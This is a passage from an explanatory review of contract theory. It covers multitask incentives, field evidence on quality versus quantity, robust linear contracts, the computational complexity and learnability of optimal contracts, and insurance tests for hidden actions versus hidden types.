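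Sales may nevertheless track profit very closely. Suppose monthly changes in demand raise or lower both by the same amount. If demand varies enough, the two will be almost perfectly correlated, yet the risk-neutral salesperson will waste just as much effort on unsuitable customers. A firm that chose its measure from past correlations could therefore be badly misled.

What matters is how each kind of effort affects the measure compared with how it affects profit. Suppose one unit of effort of kind i adds mᵢ to the measure and vᵢ to profit. With the same quadratic cost, the best commission is

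α = Σvᵢmᵢ / Σmᵢ²

and the share of the first-best surplus that it achieves is

(Σvᵢmᵢ)² / (Σvᵢ² · Σmᵢ²)

This share is 1 if the measure rewards every kind of effort in proportion to its value. For the salesperson it is 4/(4 × 2), or one half.

The problem is worse if some of the effort does harm. If each sale to an unsuitable customer cost the firm 1, the best commission would fall to 1/2 and the surplus to 0.25. The old commission of 1 would leave no surplus. Georgiadis uses the example of Volkswagen, which in 2008 planned to increase its American sales drastically and promised executives and engineers lucrative rewards for meeting their targets. They could meet them by improving the cars or by cheating. Improving the cars proved much harder, and employees disguised the emissions of the company's diesel engines.

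### A test in Chinese factories

Testing whether workers neglect unmeasured work is difficult because a researcher has to measure that work without the workers knowing. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, did this at five factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing alarm devices and fitting parts into clocks. Managers recorded how much each person produced, but they inspected no more than 5 per cent of the products and did not note who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and recorded who made it.

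After a few hours of normal work, half of the workers in each session received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The others received a letter that merely encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped, usually the next day. The targets were on average 24 per cent above normal output, and the bonuses came to about 40 per cent of base pay. Compared with encouragement alone, the bonus had these effects:

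| | All workers | Workers on a flat hourly wage | Workers already on piece rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | +16.2% | +29.0% | +3.7% |
| Defect rate | +72.4% | +97.0% | No significant change |

So the workers did give up quality for quantity, as the theory predicts, but only where they had previously earned a flat wage. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), the published version of the study, reached the same conclusion. This is probably because workers on piece rates were already producing nearly as much as they could. But base pay varied by factory and was not assigned at random, so other differences between the factories may have played a part.

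The average defect rate was 1.2 per cent with encouragement alone and 1.6 per cent with the bonus, a rise of about a third. The 72 per cent figure is larger because it comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, which compares each worker with himself and gives great weight to changes from very low levels. Output net of defects still rose, so whether the bonus was worthwhile depends on what a defect costs the firm, which the experiment was not designed to measure. The experiment confirms that workers shift their effort, but it does not show that these factories would have done best with a flat wage.

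Other studies have found smaller effects or none, perhaps because the agents knew that someone was watching. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, managers could observe quality, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality. When a journal paid its referees to meet a deadline, they reported faster without giving the editor worse advice. But their comments to authors, who did not know the referees' identities, became slightly shorter. If an employer can at least observe the part of the work she doesn't directly pay for, she may not need to weaken the incentives for the rest.

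### When the principal does not know what the agent can do

The multitask model can explain why incentives are weak, but it assumes that pay is linear. Holmstrom and Milgrom justified this assumption with their 1987 result about an agent who sees the outcomes of his work as they arrive. That result requires that the agent's risk aversion not depend on his wealth.

Suppose a salesperson makes either one sale or none each day. Yesterday's result changes his wealth, but not his attitude to risk or his chances of a sale today. The best bonus for a sale is therefore the same every day, so his total pay is a fixed sum plus a constant amount per sale. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this model best suited pay over a short period, such as a month or a quarter.

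They also suspected that linear contracts are popular mainly because they work well in many situations. Their own model did not fully capture this, and they doubted that any model could if the principal attached a probability to everything she was unsure of. Carroll agrees in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), and argues that their result comes from every day in the model being alike.

Carroll instead considers a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions and has no idea how likely the others are. She judges each contract by its guarantee, the lowest average profit she could make whatever else the agent can do. Both parties are risk-neutral, no payment can be negative, and at least one known action creates a surplus. Carroll proves that no contract has a higher guarantee than the best linear one.

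#### The guarantee

The guarantee of a linear contract is easy to calculate. Suppose the agent gets a share α of output y, and let U₀ be the most he can earn under this contract from the actions the principal knows about. Extra options cannot make him worse off, so whatever action he chooses, at whatever cost c,

E[αy] ≥ E[αy] − c ≥ U₀

For every unit she pays him, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α for herself. Therefore

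E[(1 − α)y] = (1 − α)/α · E[αy] ≥ (1 − α)/α · U₀

For example, suppose the only known action costs the agent 25 and yields 100 on average. If the agent receives half the output, he is guaranteed at least 25 on average after his costs, so the principal, who receives the other half, is guaranteed at least 25 on average too.

| Agent's share | Agent's assured payoff | Principal's guarantee | Her profit if he has no other action |
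|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 40% | 15 | 22.5 | 60 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 60% | 35 | 23.3 | 40 |
| 80% | 55 | 13.8 | 20 |

In general, if the known action yields R on average and costs c, the best share is √(c/R) and the guarantee is (√R − √c)². If the principal knows of several actions, she bases the share on the one with the largest √R − √c. If she were certain that the agent had no other action, she would offer only 25 per cent. She offers more when she is unsure, because an agent who gains more from the known action will give it up only for another that also pays her well.

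The theorem holds only if the agent's liability is limited. If he could bear any loss, the principal could sell him the whole output for 75, and no action unknown to her could reduce what she receives.

#### Why other contracts do worse

Suppose the known action yields 0, 100 or 200 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the principal pays a bonus of 140 for the top result only. The agent's expected payoff from this action is 140/4 − 25 = 10. If he has no other action, the principal's expected profit is 65, compared with 50 under an equal split. But if he also has a costless action that yields 200 with probability slightly above 1/14 and 0 otherwise, he will prefer it, and her expected profit will fall to about 60/14, or 4.3.

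Carroll's proof shows how to improve any such contract. Draw a graph with output on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical axis.

1. Mark the payment for each possible output. The average output and average pay from any action must lie somewhere in the region that these points enclose.
2. Draw a horizontal line at U₀. The agent will never choose an action whose average pay is below it.
3. Among the remaining points, find the one where output exceeds pay by the least. This is the principal's worst case, and it lies where the horizontal line meets the left edge of the region.
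4. Draw a straight line that touches the region at this point and has the whole region on or below it. Use this line as the new contract.

The line is never below the old payments, so the agent is still sure of at least U₀. Under the new contract, every possible average lies on the line, where the principal's profit rises with the agent's pay, so she gets at least as much as in the old worst case. If the line starts above zero, she can also drop the fixed payment, which saves money without changing what he does. The result is a linear contract.

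In the example, the left edge runs from zero pay at zero output to pay of 140 at an output of 200, so the line gives the agent 70 per cent of output. The agent is now guaranteed at least 45, and the principal's guarantee rises from 4.3 to 19.3. Reducing the agent's share to 50 per cent then raises the principal's guarantee to 25.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The worst case in these examples is an agent who can produce a lot of output with no effort. Carroll acknowledges that this is unrealistic, but shows that a linear contract is still best if the principal knows the minimum effort the agent needs to produce any given average output. But if that minimum also depends on how variable the output is, the best contract may include a term in the square of output.

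The theorem holds even if the principal fears only one action beyond those she knows, as long as it could be any action. She doesn't have to take every conceivable set of actions seriously. If she were sure that the unknown actions closely resembled the known ones, the theorem would no longer hold. Georgiadis mentions a related result by Nemanja Antić, in which restricting the unknown actions leads to a mixture of debt and a share of output.

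A more ordinary kind of ignorance can also justify linear contracts. Dütting and colleagues report that a linear contract gives the principal the best worst-case result when the principal knows the cost and average output of every action, but not how output varies around the average. Many employers are probably in roughly this position, and a linear contract suits them because the agent's expected pay depends only on average output.

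A principal who fears the worst might also choose her contract at random. In the example with a guarantee of 25, suppose she offers a share of one half with probability 0.6 and a share of one quarter with probability 0.4. The agent sees which share he has been given before he acts. Let R₅₀ and R₂₅ be his average outputs under the two shares, and c₅₀ and c₂₅ his costs. With half of the output he is sure of 25, and with a quarter he must like his own choice at least as much as the other one:

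R₅₀/2 − c₅₀ ≥ 25

R₂₅/4 − c₂₅ ≥ R₅₀/4 − c₅₀

Adding these gives R₅₀ + R₂₅ ≥ 100. The principal's average profit is 0.6 × R₅₀/2 + 0.4 × 3R₂₅/4 = 0.3(R₅₀ + R₂₅), so it is at least 30.

Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, derive the best random contract and find that the gain over a single contract can be arbitrarily large. Randomising helps only if the agent's options do not depend on which share the principal draws. This assumption seems reasonable, since her draw does not change what he can do. Every contract she might offer is still linear, so the result supports Carroll's explanation of the form of real contracts, but it weakens the claim that a cautious principal would choose one fixed share.

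Carroll suggests that real employers cannot describe their situation precisely and are content with a rule that does reasonably well across many rough descriptions of it. He does not insist that they calculate worst cases. This makes his account more believable but harder to test. The theory does not suit an agent who might gain a great deal from harmful actions, such as stealing the output. It also does not justify the common practice of assuming that the principal knows everything and then allowing her only linear contracts. In the example, that method gives a share of 25 per cent, while the robust share is 50 per cent.

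### How much can a linear contract lose?

A principal who knows every action available to the agent may still choose a linear contract if it costs her little. In the earlier example with three actions, the best linear contract earned her 3, compared with 3.5 from the best contract of any kind. Dütting and colleagues show that if the agent has n actions, the best contract never earns more than n times as much as the best linear one.

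The proof compares the linear contract with the first-best surplus, which is at least as large as the profit from any contract. Suppose the agent has a costless action, and number his actions in the order in which he takes them up as his share rises from 0 to 1. Let action i yield Rᵢ on average, cost him cᵢ and create a surplus of Sᵢ. At the share αᵢ where he switches to it, he is indifferent between this action and the one before:

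αᵢ(Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) = cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁

The switch therefore raises the surplus by

Sᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁ = (1 − αᵢ)(Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) ≤ (1 − αᵢ)Rᵢ

The last expression is the principal's profit when she offers the share αᵢ. When the share is 1, the agent takes the most efficient action, so the first-best surplus is the sum of at most n such steps, where the first step is the surplus from the costless action. No step can exceed the principal's profit from the best linear contract.

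The limit cannot be improved. In the following case, every share that makes the agent change his action leaves the principal with the same profit:

| Action | Average output | Cost | Surplus | Smallest share that induces it | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 90% | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 99% | 1 |

Suppose the third action always leads to results that the other two never produce. The principal can then pay only for those results, just enough to cover the agent's cost, and keep 2.8. If each average output were a thousand times the one before, instead of ten times, the ratio would be almost exactly 3.

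Such cases need several actions that differ enormously in both output and cost. If the highest average output is H times the lowest, the worst ratio grows only with the logarithm of H. Similarly, if the highest cost is C times the lowest, it grows only with the logarithm of C. A linear contract is therefore reasonably safe if the agent has few options or if the options are similar in scale.

Hidden types loosen the limit. With T equally likely types, the principal could choose the best share for a single type and ignore the rest, which ensures that the first-best surplus is at most about nT times her profit. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that she can do much better if each action costs every type the same. The first-best surplus is then at most of the order of n·log T times her profit from the best linear contract, and no smaller order holds in every case. Going from 10 types to 1,000 triples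 this limit, while the limit from targeting a single type grows a hundredfold.

These limits rule out very poor results but still allow mediocre ones. With two actions, a linear contract earns the principal at least half as much as the best contract, but few firms would happily give up half of their profit. The limits are more reassuring when she doubts her own estimates. In the project at the start of this section, giving the agent a fifth of the value earns her 0.12 less than the best contract if her estimates are right, but about 3.5 more if she has swapped the two probabilities. She should choose the simple share if she thinks the chance of that mistake is more than about 3 per cent.

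## How hard is it to compute or learn the best contract?

Finding the best contract can be hard in three ways. The usual calculus may give a wrong answer. A computer given a full description of the problem may take too long to solve it. Or the principal may not know what agents will do, and may need many trials to find out.

### When calculus gives the wrong contract

The repairman's contract relied on the first-order approach, which checks only that the agent cannot gain from a tiny change in effort. Economists also used it in the first formal models of moral hazard. Mirrlees warned that it can give the wrong contract, because every peak of the agent's payoff passes this check, not only the highest one.

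Suppose success is worth 10 to a risk-neutral principal and failure is worth nothing. The agent chooses an effort a between 0 and 1, which costs him 2.7a, and he succeeds with probability

p(a) = 0.2 + 0.6(3a² − 2a³)

This curve is S-shaped, so the first bit of effort achieves very little. If the principal pays a bonus b for success, the first-order condition is

3.6b · a(1 − a) = 2.7, or b = 0.75/(a(1 − a))

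A principal who trusts this equation will choose a bonus of about 3.6, expecting an effort of about 0.7 and an average profit of 4.31. But that effort would leave the agent with only 0.52, while no effort would give him 0.2 × 3.6 = 0.72, so he makes none and she earns 1.28. The best bonus is 4, which makes the agent indifferent between no effort and an effort of 3/4. By the usual convention, he then chooses the effort she prefers, and she earns 4.24.

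Rogerson's two conditions rule this out. The first is that higher output is always stronger evidence of effort, which means the best contract pays more for higher output. The agent's expected utility from pay is then a fixed amount plus, for each level of output, the extra utility from reaching that level multiplied by the chance of reaching it. The second condition is diminishing returns, which means each chance rises more and more slowly with effort, and so does the sum. As long as the marginal cost of effort does not fall, the agent's payoff has a single peak, and solving the equation gives that peak. The example meets the first condition but not the second. In 1988 Ian Jewitt found other conditions that make the method valid.

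### One linear program per action

If the agent has a limited number of actions, the principal can avoid the problem by writing out every incentive constraint. Let qᵢⱼ be the probability of result j when he takes action i, and tⱼ the payment for that result. The cheapest contract that induces action i solves this problem:

Minimise: Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ

Subject to: Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qₖⱼtⱼ − cₖ for every other action k, and tⱼ ≥ 0 for every result

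This is a linear program, because the payments are only multiplied by known numbers and added together. Computers can quickly solve linear programs with thousands of unknowns. Grossman and Hart's procedure compares the cheapest contract for each action, so it requires solving one program per action. In the earlier example with three actions, the principal gets 0 from no effort, 3 from some effort and 3.5 from full effort. If the agent is risk-averse, she can choose the utility he gets from each payment instead of the payment itself, which keeps the constraints linear, although her cost is not.

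*The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) points out that this method takes polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of actions and results. The resulting contract may still be hard to interpret. In an example from *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018), the best payments for six possible results are roughly 0, 0, 0.15, 3.93, 2.04 and 0.

The method also assumes that the principal can list every action and result. A project with 20 parts that can each succeed or fail has 1,048,576 possible results, even though a page may be enough to describe the project. Guruganesh and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best contract is computationally hard in some problems of this kind.

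A long list of actions can also make the best contract hard to compute. An agent who can do any selection of 20 tasks has more than a million possible actions. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that, when the project either succeeds or fails, a fast method exists if the tasks are substitutes, meaning that making one task more costly never leads the agent to drop another. If we know only that each task adds less to the chance of success when the agent does more of the others, the problem is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems quickly, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

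The same review lists as an open question whether the basic problem has a "strongly polynomial" method, in which the number of steps depends only on the number of actions and results. The time taken by known methods for linear programs also depends on how many digits the probabilities and costs have.

### Many types

When the agent's type is hidden, a contract may lead different types to take different actions. The principal can still use linear programs, but she needs one for each way of assigning actions to types. With n actions and T types, there are n^T assignments. Five actions and 20 types give about 95 trillion programs, which would take about three years to solve at a million per second. With 30 types, it would take about 30 million years. If she offers a menu of contracts, the number of assignments stays the same, but each program also needs constraints that prevent double deviations,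 in which the agent misreports his type and then takes a different action from the one assigned.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that no fast method can always find the best contract unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions. The problem is APX-hard, which means that even getting within some fixed percentage of the best profit is NP-hard. This is true both for a single contract and for a menu of contracts, even if the agent has only five actions.

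The proof uses a known problem about networks. Each town in a set is joined by road to three others, and we want to build as few fire stations as possible while giving every town a station of its own or one in a neighbouring town. In the corresponding contract problem, each town represents both a type of agent and a result. An agent will work only if the contract pays enough for his own town's result or a neighbouring town's. Each result the principal pays for reduces her profit, so she wants to pay for as few as possible while still motivating every type. A fast way to find her best contract would therefore also solve the fire station problem.

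This proof alone does not rule out good approximations. It shows that it is NP-hard to tell whether the best profit is at least 0.67820 or at most 0.67802, a difference of about 0.03 per cent, which a principal would hardly notice. For menus, however, Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022) prove in *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* that, even with four outcomes and a fixed number of actions, no fast method can guarantee any fixed share of the best profit, not even 1 per cent, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions.

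Several special cases are easier:

| | Best single contract | Best menu |
|---|---|---|
| Few types | Fast | Fast |
| Two outcomes | Fast | Fast |
| A few outcomes, but more than two | Fast | Hard, but fast to within any fixed margin |
| Few actions, many types and outcomes | Hard | Hard |

"Fast" here means polynomial time, which may still be slow in practice. With few outcomes, the best single contract lies at a point where several comparisons between actions are tied, so the principal can find it by checking all such points. With four outcomes, five actions and 20 types, there are up to about 70 million of these points.

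The best linear contract is much easier to find. As the agent's share rises, a type with five actions changes its action at most four times. Between these changes, raising the share only costs the principal money. With 20 types, she therefore needs to try at most 80 shares, plus a share of zero.

### Drawing the contract by lot

Castiglioni and colleagues found that the difficulty largely disappears if the principal can offer a menu of lotteries over contracts. The agent chooses a lottery, the principal draws a contract from it and shows it to him, and he then decides what to do.

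Suppose success is worth 3 and two types of worker are equally common. A quick worker succeeds half the time without effort and always succeeds with an effort that costs him 1/2. A slow worker always fails without effort and always succeeds with an effort that costs him 2. If the principal offers a bonus of 1 for success, only quick workers make an effort, and she earns 2 from each of them and nothing from slow workers. If she offers a bonus of 2, both types make an effort and she earns 1 from each. Either way, she averages 1 per worker, and no ordinary menu does better because there are only two outcomes.

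Now she offers a choice between a guaranteed bonus of 1 and a ticket with a one-in-three chance of a bonus of 2. Both options are worth 1/2 to a quick worker and nothing to a slow one. By the usual convention, the quick worker takes the guaranteed bonus and the slow worker takes the ticket. She earns 2 from the quick worker and an average of 1/3 from the slow one, so her average profit rises to 1.17.

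Lotteries also make the computation easier. For any given contract, the principal can work out what each type would do and what each side would get. Given a list of possible contracts, she then only has to choose the probability with which each type receives each one. Her profit and the incentive constraints are linear in these probabilities, so a single linear program is enough. The list is enormous, but Castiglioni and colleagues show that a computer can solve the program without writing the whole list out.

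Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and gets as close to the best possible profit as the principal likes. It cannot always reach that profit exactly, because sometimes no menu is best. The principal may always be able to gain a little more by making some payment larger and less likely, much as Mirrlees's principal could always gain by making a penalty harsher and rarer.

The scheme needs a lottery that both parties trust. Once a worker has taken the ticket, the principal knows he is slow, and she would like the draw to give him the bonus of 2. A quick worker who expected her to rig the draw would take the ticket too.

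#### How much menus are worth

Menus are hard to compute, which matters because they can do much better than a single contract. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) shows that their advantage can be much larger than a factor of two, which had been an open question. The advantage can grow in proportion to the number of actions with only three types, and in proportion to the logarithm of the number of types with only two actions.

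Lotteries can add even more. In one family of examples, the best randomised menu earns more than the best ordinary menu by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of types. An ordinary menu of linear contracts is no better than a single contract, since every agent takes the highest share on offer, but a menu of lotteries over shares can be valuable. A single linear program of moderate size finds the best such menu. That menu may include shares above 100 per cent, even though the principal loses money whenever one is drawn.

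These worst cases are built to make the gaps as large as possible, so we can't infer from them how much a typical employer would gain. If each type can only work or not work, for example, the best single share earns at least a fixed fraction of what the best randomised menu of shares earns, however many types there are.

### Sequences of decisions

Many principals deal with the same agent repeatedly while circumstances change. Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, study a general model of this. In each period, each party privately observes something about the current state. The agent reports what he saw, perhaps falsely, and the principal recommends an action to him. Both then act, which determines their rewards and influences the next state. The principal commits in advance to a policy that may depend on everything that has happened so far. The model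 has no separate payments, but her later actions can reward or punish the agent.

In general, finding the principal's best policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Those problems include every problem in NP and probably much harder ones. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard even in the special case where the principal acts alone and can never see the state directly.

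The problem becomes manageable under what Gan and colleagues call hindsight observability, which means that at the end of each period both parties learn the true state and everything each of them saw and did. An algorithm can then find a policy within any chosen distance of the best one, in time polynomial in the size of the problem, the number of periods and the precision required.

The number of possible histories is still enormous. If each period can go in ten ways, 20 periods can go in 10²⁰ ways. But what can happen next depends only on the latest state and actions, so the algorithm does not treat each history separately. Working backwards from the last period, it finds, for each state and pair of actions, which pairs of future payoffs the principal could bring about for herself and the agent. Each set of payoff pairs is a two-dimensional shape, which a polygon can approximate closely.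 In every period, the principal then picks a point from the next period's polygon as her promise to the agent.

The best contract can be hard to compute unless both parties learn what happened. Suppose the principal sees everything, the agent makes all the decisions without seeing anything, and whatever one gains the other loses. The principal will tell the agent nothing, so her payoff depends on how well he can do without any information, and computing that is PSPACE-hard. Now suppose he can leave this task for another one, where her advice would help him. She wants to promise just enough help to get him to switch, but that amount depends on how well he would do if he stayed, so finding it means solving the PSPACE-hard problem.

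This assumption is demanding for many principal-agent relationships. A landlord who learned at the end of each season exactly how the tenant had used the cattle could punish the tenant in the next. The tenant's action would then be hidden only temporarily, which would remove most of the original problem.

### Learning by trial and error

So far, the principal has known the probabilities and costs. If she does not, she can learn by trying different contracts. Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, study a principal who posts one contract in each of S rounds, for example on a website where people do small jobs for pay. In each round an agent chooses the response that is best for him, and she sees only the result. All values and payments lie between 0 and 1.

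They measure her loss by her regret, the total profit she gives up compared with using the best single contract from the start. If her regret grows more slowly than S, her average loss per round eventually falls to zero. With m possible outcomes, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

| | Regret of their algorithm | Least regret any algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
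| Any contract with payments from 0 to 1 | √m · S^(1 − 1/(2m + 1)) | S^(1 − 1/(m + 2)) |
| Linear contracts | S^(2/3) | S^(2/3) |

For general contracts, regret grows almost as fast as the number of rounds, S. To bring the average loss per round down to 0.1, the principal needs at least about 10^(m + 2) rounds, where m is the number of outcomes. That is 100,000 rounds for three outcomes and a trillion for ten. With linear contracts, she needs only about 1,000 rounds, regardless of the number of outcomes.

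#### Why shares are easier to learn

A small change in the contract can make the agent switch actions, so the principal's profit can change sharply. With a linear contract, however, she can safely err by setting the agent's share slightly too high. In the earlier example with three actions, a share of 50 per cent induces full effort and earns her 3. At 51 per cent she earns 2.94, but at 49 per cent the agent switches to some effort and she earns only 2.04. In general, a slightly higher share never leads the agent to an action with a lower average output, so the most she can lose is the extra share.

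She can therefore try k evenly spaced shares, knowing that one of them lies just above the best share and costs her at most 1/k per round. Standard learning methods lose about √(kS) in finding the best of k options. Her total regret is then about

√(kS) + S/k

The two terms are equal when k = S^(1/3), which gives a regret of order S^(2/3).

Far fewer small changes to a general contract are safe for the principal. In the same example, the best contract pays 3 for the top result and nothing for the others, and earns the principal 3.5. If she also pays 0.01 for the middle result, the agent switches to some effort and her profit falls to about 2.5. Suppose she instead raises each payment by 1 per cent of what she would have kept from that result, which adds 0.01 for the middle result and 0.04 for the top one. The agent still makes full effort, and her profit falls only to 3.465.

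It is always fairly safe for the principal to give the agent a little of her remaining profit, because he then cares slightly more about what she wants. Zhu and colleagues show that changing the contract in a slightly different direction is safe too, so the safe contracts near any given one form a narrow cone. Their algorithm chooses trial contracts whose cones together cover all possible contracts. When a contract sets a separate payment for each outcome, the number of cones needed grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

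#### When general contracts are learnable

The discouraging bound holds even if the principal faces the same kind of agent in every round. But Zhu and colleagues prove it with examples in which the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, so it does not rule out faster learning when agents have few actions. Dütting and colleagues report a 2024 result that avoids the exponential growth if more costly actions make better outcomes more likely and effort has diminishing returns.

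Low regret with linear contracts means only that the principal soon does nearly as well as she would with the best linear contract, which may earn her less than the best contract of any kind.

Another important assumption is that each agent considers only the current round. This is reasonable for a stranger who does one job online, but a permanent employee might do poor work when his share is low to persuade his employer to raise it.

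Gan and colleagues obtain regret of the same order, S^(2/3), for both the principal and the agent when the two repeat a sequence of decisions S times without knowing at first how the state changes. Their method also requires hindsight observability, and it relies on the agent to be honest while both sides are learning, even though the agent's incentive to deviate disappears only in the long run.

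### Learning from a pilot study

A principal may also be able to study a sample of agents before she sets her terms. Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, gives the example of a music platform that tests different royalties on a few musicians before changing them for everyone. The platform wants a share that earns within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. When the value of the output is at most 1, the number of musicians it has to sample is of the order of

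ln(1/δ)/ε²

The number of samples needed does not depend on how many actions or outcomes there are. Earlier bounds included an extra term that grew with the number of actions or with the precision required. No method can improve on the new bound by more than a constant factor, because an earlier paper showed that this many samples are necessary even with two types and two actions.

The same number of samples is enough to estimate the profit from every possible share at once, even though a single share already requires a sample of the same order. This is again because an agent's average output never falls when his share rises. That limits how erratically profit can vary with the share, so the platform can learn about all shares from a fairly small set of them.

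Learning from a sample is quicker than trial and error. To get within 0.01 of the best share, a principal needs about 10,000 samples or about a million rounds of trial and error, ignoring constant factors. But learning from a sample requires her to know much more about each person. The theorem assumes that she can calculate what she would have earned from the sampled musicians under any share, while a real pilot study shows only how each musician responded to the shares he was offered.

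Høgsgaard's proof requires a sample of about 3 million to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, a result within 0.1 of the best. Høgsgaard did not try to minimise the constant factors, so the true requirement may be far lower. The theorem is better evidence about how the sample has to grow than about how large a pilot study should be.

### Are the inputs ever known?

An algorithm for the best contract is not much use to a principal who does not know the numbers to put into it. The linear programs, for example, need the cost of every action and the probability of every result. Carroll (2018), in *Design for Weakly Structured Environments*, argues that real preferences and information are too complex for any model with a fixed list of parameters, and that in anything close to a real design problem "there is no hope of describing the exact optimum". His argument is about economic design in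 general, but it clearly applies to these programs.

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen accept this criticism of optimal contracts in *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (2024), but they argue that contracts are moving online, where a principal may make thousands of similar deals and learn what she does not know from the recorded results. They also expect contracts to matter for AI agents, which may have a huge number of possible actions but may also respond to incentives more rationally than people do.

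The two sides are closer than this suggests. Carroll recommends learning from past data when the same mechanism is run repeatedly. He also defends results that guarantee only part of the best profit, arguing that half of the optimum is a decent start when exact optimisation is hard. And he praises a contract by Sylvain Chassang for a wealth manager who cannot be made to share losses. The investor raises and lowers the manager's share of the gains according to past performance, and can thereby come close to the effect of a contract that shares both gains and losses. The method draws on the theory of learning with low regret and requires almost no assumptions about the investments.

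Carroll's objection is strongest against computing an exact optimum from guessed inputs. It is weaker against the hardness results, since a problem that is hard when the principal knows everything is no easier when she does not. The reply that she can learn a good contract by trial and error works better the more often she can repeat the deal. A platform that posts thousands of similar jobs a day can soon find a good commission this way, but a board that hires a chief executive every few years has too few trials to learn from.

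## How can data tell hidden actions from hidden types?

Drivers with generous insurance may have more accidents because the cover makes them careless (a hidden action) or because accident-prone drivers buy more of it (a hidden type). Either cause may produce the same pattern in an insurer's records.

Suppose half of all drivers have full cover, and 12 per cent of them have an accident each year, compared with 8 per cent of drivers with basic cover. Either explanation fits these figures, but the two lead to different predictions if everyone has the same cover:

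| Accident rate | Cover makes drivers careless | Riskier drivers buy more cover |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who now have full cover | 12% | 12% |
| Drivers who now have basic cover | 8% | 8% |
| All drivers, if everyone had full cover | 12% | 10% |
| All drivers, if everyone had basic cover | 8% | 10% |

If coverage makes drivers careless, the insurer can prevent accidents by raising the deductible. If coverage only attracts riskier drivers, a higher deductible prevents no accidents, and the insurer needs a better way to screen its customers.

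### The positive-correlation test

Before separating the two explanations, a researcher can check whether there is any correlation to explain. Chiappori and Salanié (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, proposed a test that many others have since used. It estimates two equations together:

Cover: a driver buys full cover if Xβ + ε > 0

Claims: a driver has an accident if Xγ + η > 0

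X stands for all the facts the insurer uses to set the premium, β and γ are the weights on those facts, and ε and η are what the facts leave unexplained. If drivers who buy more cover than the facts predict also have more accidents than the facts predict, ε and η are positively correlated. The standard models of hidden actions and of hidden types both predict this, so a positive correlation would show that something is hidden, but not whether it is actions or types.

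The researcher has to control for everything the insurer knows. Suppose city drivers have more accidents and buy more cover, and the insurer charges them more for it. A researcher who left out where people live would find a correlation between cover and accidents even though nothing was hidden from the insurer. Georges Dionne, Christian Gouriéroux and Charles Vanasse argued in 2001 that one earlier correlation probably came from an incomplete model of this kind.

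A driver's past record causes special difficulty because the insurer uses it to set the premium, but it also depends on how carefully he drove before. According to *Do the Better Insured Cause More Damage?*, Chiappori and Salanié avoided this problem by studying young French drivers who did not yet have a record. They found no evidence that those with more cover had more accidents than the insurer would expect.

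One objection is that beginners may not yet know how risky they are, and so have no private information to use. Alma Cohen's 2005 study of an Israeli insurer supports this. She found no correlation between coverage and accidents among new drivers, but a positive one among drivers with more than three years' experience. The French result may therefore be weak evidence about experienced drivers.

The form of the test may also affect the result. In *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance with Deep Learning*, Maliar and Salanié point out that most studies assume the correlation between risk and cover is the same for every kind of customer and impose a simple formula on how people choose cover. They relaxed both assumptions and still found only a small correlation.

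### When tastes hide the selection

A lack of correlation between insurance coverage and claims doesn't rule out hidden actions or hidden types, because the effects of two kinds of hidden type can cancel out. Finkelstein and McGarry (2006), in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, found this in American long-term care insurance, which helps pay for nursing homes.

Finkelstein and McGarry used a survey of older people, whose average age was 78 in 1995. About 11 per cent had long-term care insurance. Respondents estimated their chance of moving to a nursing home within five years, and the survey later recorded who did. The average estimate was 18 per cent, and 16 per cent moved. To work out what insurers would have known about each person, the researchers used companies' application forms and the industry's own model of nursing home use.

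Among people whom insurers would have treated alike, those who gave themselves a higher chance of entering a nursing home were more likely both to enter one and to have insurance. Yet people with insurance were no more likely to enter a nursing home than people without it.

The likely explanation is advantageous selection by cautious people. People who were wealthier, used more preventive health care or wore seat belts were more likely to have insurance and less likely to need a nursing home. Insurers used none of these facts to set prices.

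Some invented figures show how caution can hide the effect of risk. Suppose 800 people look identical to an insurer:

| | People | Chance of entering a nursing home | Share who buy insurance | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, low risk | 300 | 10% | 40% | 120 |
| Cautious, high risk | 100 | 30% | 60% | 60 |
| Less cautious, low risk | 100 | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Less cautious, high risk | 300 | 30% | 20% | 60 |

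Among both cautious and incautious people, those at high risk are 20 percentage points more likely to buy insurance. But half of buyers and half of non-buyers are low-risk, so both groups have an average risk of 20 per cent, and the correlation test detects no link between risk and buying insurance.

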